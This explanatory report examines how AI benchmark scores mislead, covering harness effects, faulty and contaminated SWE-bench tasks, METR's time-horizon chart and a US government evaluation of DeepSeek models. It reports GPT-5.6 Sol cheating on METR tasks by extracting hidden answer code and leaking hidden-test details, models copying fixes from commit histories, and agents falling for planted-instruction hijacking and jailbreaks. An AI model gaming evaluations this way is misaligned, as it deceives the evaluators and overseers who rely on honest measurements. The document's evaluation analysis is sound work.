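A company choosing whether to use Astra in Codex has more reason to look at the 99.9% score, because Codex also retains reasoning and compacts long histories. TNW points out that OpenAI documents both features and any developer can use them. Retained reasoning also seems reasonable to allow by ARC Prize's own standard of matching human conditions, since human players remember what they were thinking one move earlier. ARC Prize applied that standard to the results from a third harness, PRO-LONG, where Astra could write and run code and built a maze solver for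 one game. It treats those results as the joint performance of model and tools, because its human players had no code interpreter.

I think the adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do, but it doesn't reliably show whether Astra beats its rivals. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness and 30.16% with the Standard one. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, a near-perfect score with a favourable harness no longer shows that Astra is better than Opus 5, which does half as well as Astra with the Standard harness.

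ARC Prize has settled on publishing both. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with the harness that produced it.

### How far the set-up moves other scores

Epoch AI has measured similar effects on other tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that also has faulty tasks, changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The harness affected scores more than any other part of the benchmark set-up.

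Scores on simple question-and-answer tests vary less. Popular testing libraries use different prompt wording and randomness settings for GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the science test GPQA. Epoch tried several combinations with gpt-oss, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and got averages from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, a single run has a standard error of about three points, and Epoch did not find the differences statistically significant. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* repeated the range without that qualification, making the prompt look more important than the evidence warrants. Epoch also found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores matched independent runs, so the problems with o3 and Astra don't justify distrusting every number a company publishes.

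The company that hosts a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. Epoch ran GPQA Diamond on open-weight models through a range of hosting providers, and GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best and below 40% with the worst. Some providers rejected requests under load, while others cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised. Epoch counted every failed request as a wrong answer, which it would not normally do for its public leaderboard. The range therefore exaggerates differences in answer quality, although customers would have encountered the same failures.

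Failed requests have affected FrontierMath too. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, eight of the 48 problems ran into connection errors, and Epoch generally had to mark these as incorrect. Grok 4 scored 2%.

### What to know before comparing two scores

To compare two scores, a reader needs the basic conditions of each test (model version, harness, reasoning effort and number of runs) and some further details:

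- whether customers can use the version that the testers ran
- the edition of the test, and any tasks the testers left out (OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3)
- what tools the model had and what it could remember
- the token limit and cost, and whether the publisher chose the best of several settings, as OpenAI did in its Astra tables
- the company that hosted the model, and how the testers counted failed requests
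- the margin of error
- who had seen the tasks or the answers beforehand.

The number of runs is easy to overlook when scores agree. In its *FrontierMath Tier 4* comparison of several models, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro once through its web app and once through its API. The model solved six of the 48 problems each time, but not the same six, for a total of eight different problems across the two runs.

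Two tests rarely match on every point, and disclosing the differences doesn't show how much each one matters. Measuring that requires changing one condition while holding the rest fixed. ARC Prize did this for Astra's harness, at a cost of some tens of thousands of dollars per run. For o3, even one run of the released model on OpenAI's original 180 problems would have eliminated one possible explanation for the differing scores. Publishers should also keep a record of revisions to their scores. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that figures routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and he proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

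## SWE-bench: coding scores from tests with faulty tasks

Epoch could correct FrontierMath's faulty problems and rescore the models because each problem has one right answer. Programmers can fix a bug in many ways, however, and a fix that works may fail a test written for a different one. This has been a problem for SWE-bench, whose Verified version has been the standard coding test in launch posts for most of the past two years.

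### How a task works

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023. They drew its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. *UTBoost* (2025), a paper on grading coding agents, gives the total as 2,294 tasks. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that the project's programmers have since dealt with. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's code) from before the fix. It then edits the code, and these changes are called the patch.

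SWE-bench grades a patch by running tests that the model doesn't have access to, and the patch must pass all of them. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch solves the issue. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which helps catch patches that break something else.

The programmers who resolved the issue wrote the new tests to check their own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in which a user complains that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores one of its settings. A patch passes only if it produces a warning in the exact words the maintainers chose in a discussion the model can't read.

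### How Verified became the standard

OpenAI used SWE-bench under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking severe risks, to judge how well models could work on their own. Impossible tasks would make models look less capable than they were, so OpenAI could underestimate the risk. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI said the filter was probably overzealous. In August 2024 it published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, along with the developers' ratings.

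GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which supports OpenAI's claim that it removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

Developers soon began listing Verified scores in their launch tables. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, writes that the scores also appeared in sales decks and executive briefings. He cites a survey of 100 corporate chief information officers, which found that companies had begun routinely considering outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and was confident that only 5–10% of its tasks were flawed, mainly because three people had checked each one.

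### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

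Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct patch didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description left out. One such task came from a patch that fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but the description included only one of them. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

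OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which was not requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 wrote in its private reasoning that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so in the worst cases another model checked that it had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced a reference fix from a fragment of the issue, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a fix from the task's ID number alone. These examples are hard to explain unless the models had seen the material in training. But OpenAI didn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall,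 so readers can't tell from these examples how much memory raised any model's score.

OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting the scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### Was 83.6% the limit?

Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% were faulty, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If the tests for those 82 rejected every correct patch, no model could score above 83.6% with correct patches alone, and the record of 80.9% was already close to that limit.

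OpenAI found flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks it had chosen because o3 kept failing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* made the benchmark look much worse by reporting that figure for all its tasks. Tasks with overly strict tests would be overrepresented among the 138, and the other 362 are probably much fairer, since o3 regularly passed them. Counting only the flawed tasks among the 138 gives a reasonable minimum of 16.4% for the whole benchmark, which is still well above Epoch's estimate.

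Later models exceeded the supposed limit of 83.6%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, gives scores of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. A score of 95% means passing 475 tasks, and only 418 were outside the faulty group, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. OpenAI had called these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so it hadn't ruled out some successes. A model might have memorised the original fix, or it might have guessed well, since `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets annotations. The score alone doesn't show which happened, but a score above 83.6% is a reason to ask the developer about memorisation.

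### The same problem in SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and more realistic. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored highest at launch, with 23.3%, when most top models were scoring over 70% on Verified. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, adopted Pro for its public dashboard of AI progress, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

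The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged people not to switch to it. The post reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude, which found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let users register without an email address, but the tests supplied an email address every time. In another task, the project's programmers had mistakenly made an "is not one of" operator behave exactly like "is one of", and a correct patch would have failed the tests.

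OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, used an automated filter to flag 286 suspect tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while separate panels of five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

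If 30% of the tasks rejected every correct patch, a model could not honestly score above 70%, ten points below the top score. But some of the broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete patch can pass, and those tasks don't lower the limit. The table lists them separately, with task counts and limits calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks | AI-assisted review | Engineers' review |
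|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Limit if all of them reject correct patches | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is thin tests | 30 | 69 |
| Limit without counting those | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The two reviews counted 170 and 180 tasks as unfair to good solutions, or about 23–25% of the benchmark. Their counts of broken tasks differ more, by 49. A commenter on the LessWrong post who had audited all of SWE-bench Pro considered 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable.

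The top score is therefore four or five points above the adjusted limit, which means the model passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose tests should have been unfair to it. The model may have guessed correctly on some of these and remembered the answers to others. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI itself mentioned "evidence of memorization" on Pro in its launch post for GPT-5.5. Some models also found the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because models were copying fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

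### Patches that should have failed

OpenAI's audits were better suited to finding unfair failures than undeserved passes. OpenAI chose the Verified tasks because o3 had failed them, and its filter for Pro relied partly on records of failed attempts. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined passing patches instead. An AI agent listed the requirements in each issue and wrote new tests for any that a passing patch seemed to miss. The researchers kept a new test only if the original human fix passed it, and a second agent threw out tests that required more than the issue did.

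Yao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on every task in the two SWE-bench sets. On Verified, 61 of its 805 passing patches broke a requirement, and excluding them lowers its score from 80.5% to 74.4%. On Pro, 219 of 751 did, and the score falls from 51.4% to 36.4%. The method can only lower a score, because Yao and colleagues didn't recheck the failed patches, some of which were probably correct. AI agents also judged what each issue required. Even so, the 29.2% of passing patches that broke a requirement on Pro suggests that thin tests are more common than OpenAI's estimate of 4–9% of tasks, as does the LessWrong audit.

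A patch that meets every stated requirement may still not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, asked project maintainers to review AI-written patches for Verified tasks. The share they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. METR points out that the models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. It still considers benchmarks useful as one piece of evidence.

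Small differences between leading models deserve particular caution. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found no statistically reliable difference in any of 29 pairs of top entries on the Verified leaderboard. Changing only the harness can move a score by more than the gaps between these entries.

### OpenAI as co-creator, competitor and auditor

OpenAI helped to make Verified, competed on it, and then declared it unfit for use. The Decoder saw a possible commercial motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source ones, but there is little evidence of bad faith. OpenAI reported contamination in its own model as well as its competitors', exposed faults in a benchmark it had promoted, and withdrew its advice on Pro within five months. The LessWrong author also accepted the criticism of Verified, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its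 *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI's methods are easier to criticise. It recommended Pro after checking it for contamination but before auditing the tasks. It also used its own model, o3, to decide which Verified tasks to examine. Dropping the 82 faulty tasks and rescoring every model would therefore tend to help o3 more than a rival that had failed different tasks. OpenAI has published no such rescoring, so it hasn't benefited from this. But Ganhotra notes that it didn't release its verdicts on individual tasks after either audit, although it had released the developers' ratings in 2024. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't check its judgements or rescore models themselves.

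The benchmarks' makers have said little. In June 2026 SWE-bench's website still described Verified as a subset "for reliable evaluation". Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to the July audit. The commenter who audited all of Pro reported the problems to its repository and got no answer.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a rule in his article, which is dated 15 November 2026 and which *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, has accepted: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would publish four things with it:

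- the results of a manual review of the tasks, including what the reviewers removed
- the unstated requirements that the tests assume, such as function names
- the checks for leaked tasks and answers
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how anyone had vetted it.

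The second score would be especially useful because readers can't calculate it from the overall score. Suppose a model solves 400 of Verified's 500 tasks, for a score of 80%. Its score on the 418 tasks outside the faulty group could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on how many of the 82 faulty tasks it passed. Anyone with a list of the faulty tasks and the model's result on each task could calculate the exact figure.

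Making that list takes a lot of labor. The Verified audit assigned at least six engineers to each task, which comes to at least 828 individual reviews, and assigning five engineers to each of Pro's 286 suspect tasks adds another 1,430. Automation is cheaper but less reliable. Yao and colleagues tested a version of their method that audits a sample of patches and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. It cost $4,037 in model fees for three other coding benchmarks, about 85% less than auditing every patch. It caught 72% of the patches that the full audit rejected, but about half of the patches it rejected had passed the full audit. Auditors would also have to repeat some of this work for each new model, because they often discover that a test is too weak only when a faulty patch passes it.

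Once the unstated requirements are public, they can end up in training data, and later models may pass the strict tests without having become better programmers. Publishing them adds little risk for Verified and the public part of Pro, because the original fixes are already online. The owner of a private benchmark has more to protect, and could publish only the totals while letting an outside auditor see the individual tasks.

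## METR's time-horizon chart and how it is read

METR's time-horizon chart shows how long a software task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR has discussed the chart's weaknesses since it first published the research, whereas SWE-bench scores had appeared in launch posts for well over a year before OpenAI documented how many of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. Many readers ignore the weaknesses METR describes. In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Thomas Kwa, who was one of the research's main authors, told the magazine he expected the hype to "strip out all the caveats". METR recommended the article in a progress report as "particularly nuanced".

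### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It works as follows:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can grade. The original 170 comprised 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take from about a minute to many hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours.
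2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, and estimates a time for tasks where it has none.
3. The model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
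6. To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws a new random sample from its own tasks, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. It does this thousands of times, a procedure called bootstrapping, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

If h is the horizon and t the length of a task, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

The second quantity that METR fits, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 0.7, a model with a four-hour horizon should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. With a β of 0.4, the same model should reach 80% only on tasks of about 22 minutes or less. Two models with the same horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they do short tasks. Because the curve has only these two quantities, it can flatten to fit a model's new successes on very long tasks, which can lower the model's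 80% horizon even though the model has improved.

METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. In the original research, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes

METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings, which is two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. In a METR note from January 2026, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

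The estimate still shows that Opus 4.5 was far ahead of GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023. Even the bottom of the interval is 27 times as long. The estimate is much weaker evidence that Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5, whose horizon of about three hours falls well inside the interval. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set raises all their horizons. But Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

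The interval stretches further upwards than downwards because METR has few tasks long enough for the best models to fail. This problem soon got worse. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee thinks it did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. He points out that the jump might be a statistical artefact, and David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

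### What people do with the chart

*How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 Indian Express feature that The Star also ran, describes Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's horizons. The reporter writes that it is perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. That is an impression of investors' mood and doesn't show that the chart decided any particular investment. According to the feature, technology optimists use the chart to argue that artificial general intelligence is close, while people worried about AI safety use it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. It adds that some chief executives have changed strategy because they believe AI might replace whole departments.

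Forecasters explicitly extrapolate from the chart. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay for the newsletter Transformer. After METR updated its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, and took this to suggest that AGI was about three years away. Kwa had warned about such extrapolations. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about how fast the growth itself speeds up can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to show which version of the assumption is right.

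News reports often leave out the unit of measurement. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Epoch AI describes the method accurately, but its short version refers to "the longest task that the model can complete". Under the curve above, a model with a four-hour horizon would finish some 16-hour tasks and fail some that take much less than four hours.

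METR has contributed to this confusion. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the duration at which an agent is "predicted to succeed half the time". But in the summary of its original blog post, which Witkin quotes, METR proposes measuring "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and doesn't mention the 50%, so a journalist who copied that summary would leave out the most important caveat.

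### Kwa's corrections

Kwa's January note lists what he thinks people get wrong. The main points are these:

- A model with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work alone for four hours. The figure refers to human labour, and the model usually finishes much faster.
- People can't safely delegate every task shorter than the horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are costly or hard to spot.
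- Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. A model may need help half as often, but its failures may also become more complicated and take people longer to fix.
- Horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), researchers applied a similar method to existing benchmarks in other fields, often with less robust data. Kwa summarises the results as similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.
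- Nobody can yet estimate a horizon for 99% reliability. That would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with faults in well under 1% of them.
- A horizon of months or years has no clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others.

Kwa stands by the long-run trend of time horizons doubling every six or seven months, and by its extrapolation to tasks of one working month (167 hours) around 2030. He considers both more important than the horizon of any particular model.

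### Are the human times too long?

Witkin's essay criticizes both the trend and the individual figures. He objects mainly to the human times for the 97 middle-length tasks. METR recruited engineers for these tasks mostly through its staff's professional networks and used 286 successful attempts, about three per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. The pay plausibly lengthened the times, but the effect has not been measured.

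His better evidence comes from METR's own paper. METR gave some real problems from its own code to outside engineers and to the staff who maintained that code, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. The outsiders spent much of their time becoming familiar with the code. So a five-hour task in METR's data may take an hour or less for someone who already knows the project. A company that wants to replace its own experienced programmers should account for this difference when reading the horizons.

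METR has argued that such errors hardly matter for the trend. If every estimate of human completion time were ten times too long, the line would move down but keep the same slope. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. Familiarity with a project can save someone hours on a long task but not on one that takes ten seconds, so the estimates for the longest tasks may be the most inflated.

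The reply is correct in principle, and a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Horizons rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.7 months. If METR's times are accurate for short tasks but five times too long for the longest, the doubling time becomes 6.8 months. If the longest times are 18 times too long, it becomes 10.5 months. In either case, progress would be much slower than the chart suggests, but still exponential and fast. That is hard to reconcile with Witkin's conclusion that no meaningful inference is possible.

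He also objected that METR's intervals treat the human times as exact, and predicted that intervals for those times would be enormous. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, later tested a version of this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The intervals for the models' horizons widened by only 14%, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less secure, because every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's engineers, as a group, were slower or faster than average by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, the opposite direction from Witkin's criticism. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time,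 and asked METR for the data.

METR did not comment to Transformer before the essay appeared. In his note, Kwa concedes some of the same points, including one from his colleague Tom Cunningham: most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent mistake in estimating them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The problem remained after the January update. METR reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

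### Too few tasks, and tasks that developers can train for

In the original set, only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, and most of the progress in 2025 fell in that range. Solving one or two more of these tasks could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, areas where developers were already working hard to improve their models. Training on similar problems could therefore raise a model's horizon, even if the developer didn't intend it. Public solutions are another risk. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 groups of middle-length tasks to METR's records and found that 11 had solutions online.

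None of this shows that a developer gamed the chart. But Kwa acknowledges that developers can turn anything a computer can grade into training material. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do.

A single number can also be a poor summary when tasks are sparse. When METR first published the chart, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. It had succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but on none of the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The fitted curve smoothed over this drop. An engineer would learn more from the drop, which might have more to do with a weakness in cybersecurity than with task length.

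Other curves give much the same exponential trend as the logistic curve, which some critics had suspected of producing it. The relation between task length and difficulty is a more serious problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the usual assumption that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 falls within this easier range. Growth since then has mostly been in the range where Fithian found the usual assumption close to correct.

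In March 2026 METR disclosed a mistake in its own regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The correction was small compared with the uncertainty intervals, but METR warned that such modeling choices mattered more as models came close to solving all its tasks.

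### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three horizons

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR published three estimates:

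| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates differ so much because the curve depends on failures on long tasks to bring it down. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes pushed the 50% point far beyond any length that the tasks can measure reliably.

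None of the three treatments is clearly right. The usual rule may understate Sol's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the cheating as success gives Sol credit for programming it didn't do. METR said none of the figures was a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI, it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

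Press coverage mostly included METR's warning. Transformer put it in the headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating and called the performance figures barely usable. R&D World gave all three estimates, and a month later eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained how the scoring rules produced them. But Transformer also used the 11.3-hour estimate to rank Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, a comparison that METR's warning hardly supports.

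OpenAI had less reason to promote these results. Its system card described the cheating and other misbehaviour, according to Transformer. OpenAI promoted Sol on its launch page with other tests, including the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Sol scored within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at roughly half the estimated cost.

Publishing three figures worked better than publishing one with a wide interval. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is easy to quote without its range of 5 to 66 hours. Sol's highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 24, so a reporter who quoted only one would have had to explain the choice. The cheating was also more newsworthy than the score, which won't be true of most uncertain results. METR used a simpler format for such a result in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gave the horizon as between 75 and 350 minutes and put the single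 estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets.

### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put a caveat in the title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which goes on to warn that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

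*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article gives the doubling time as 3.6 months. Its headline and opening leave out the success rate, as earlier coverage often did, but both mention that the models fell short on judgement. METR had long warned that its tasks were too tidy, and more readers seem to have heard the warning once METR tested the weakness and had a result to report.

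On the day of the update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google showed AI doing far worse on real work than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's figures do show a large gap. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work and 35% of those needing four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March.

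Fitting a METR-style curve to each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The estimate is crude because each curve has only two points, but it implies a doubling about every five months. That is close to METR's pace, though the October horizon is nearly 20 times shorter than a 40-hour week. Much of that difference could come from who was timed. If insiders are 5 to 18 times faster than METR's engineers, a 40-hour task on METR's scale would take an OpenAI researcher who knows the code between two and eight hours.

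OpenAI's breakdown of success rates by type of work is more useful than either time horizon to a manager deciding what to delegate. The company's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models.

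## The US government's evaluations of DeepSeek

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has twice reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that became famous in January 2025 with R1, a strong model with a low reported training cost. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI released its September 2025 report alongside a cabinet secretary's claim of American dominance. Its May 2026 report had no such statement attached, and one of its findings favoured DeepSeek.

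### A mandate to test Chinese models

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department renamed it and described it as "pro-innovation, pro-science" (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026, *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*). The following month, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI also had to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.

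An order to publish makes it harder to bury a result that favours the other side, but this order also determined whose faults CAISI would look for. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) describes a government memo from the same summer that said the State and Commerce Departments were already testing how closely Chinese models followed Beijing's talking points. A State Department official said the government might release the results to raise awareness of the risks. The article doesn't link the test questions to CAISI, but it shows that officials saw that such results could be used to persuade before CAISI published any.

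### The results of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the main findings:

- The best US model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.
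- One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to fall for hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads.
- With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The US models answered 8%.
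- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives.
- Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

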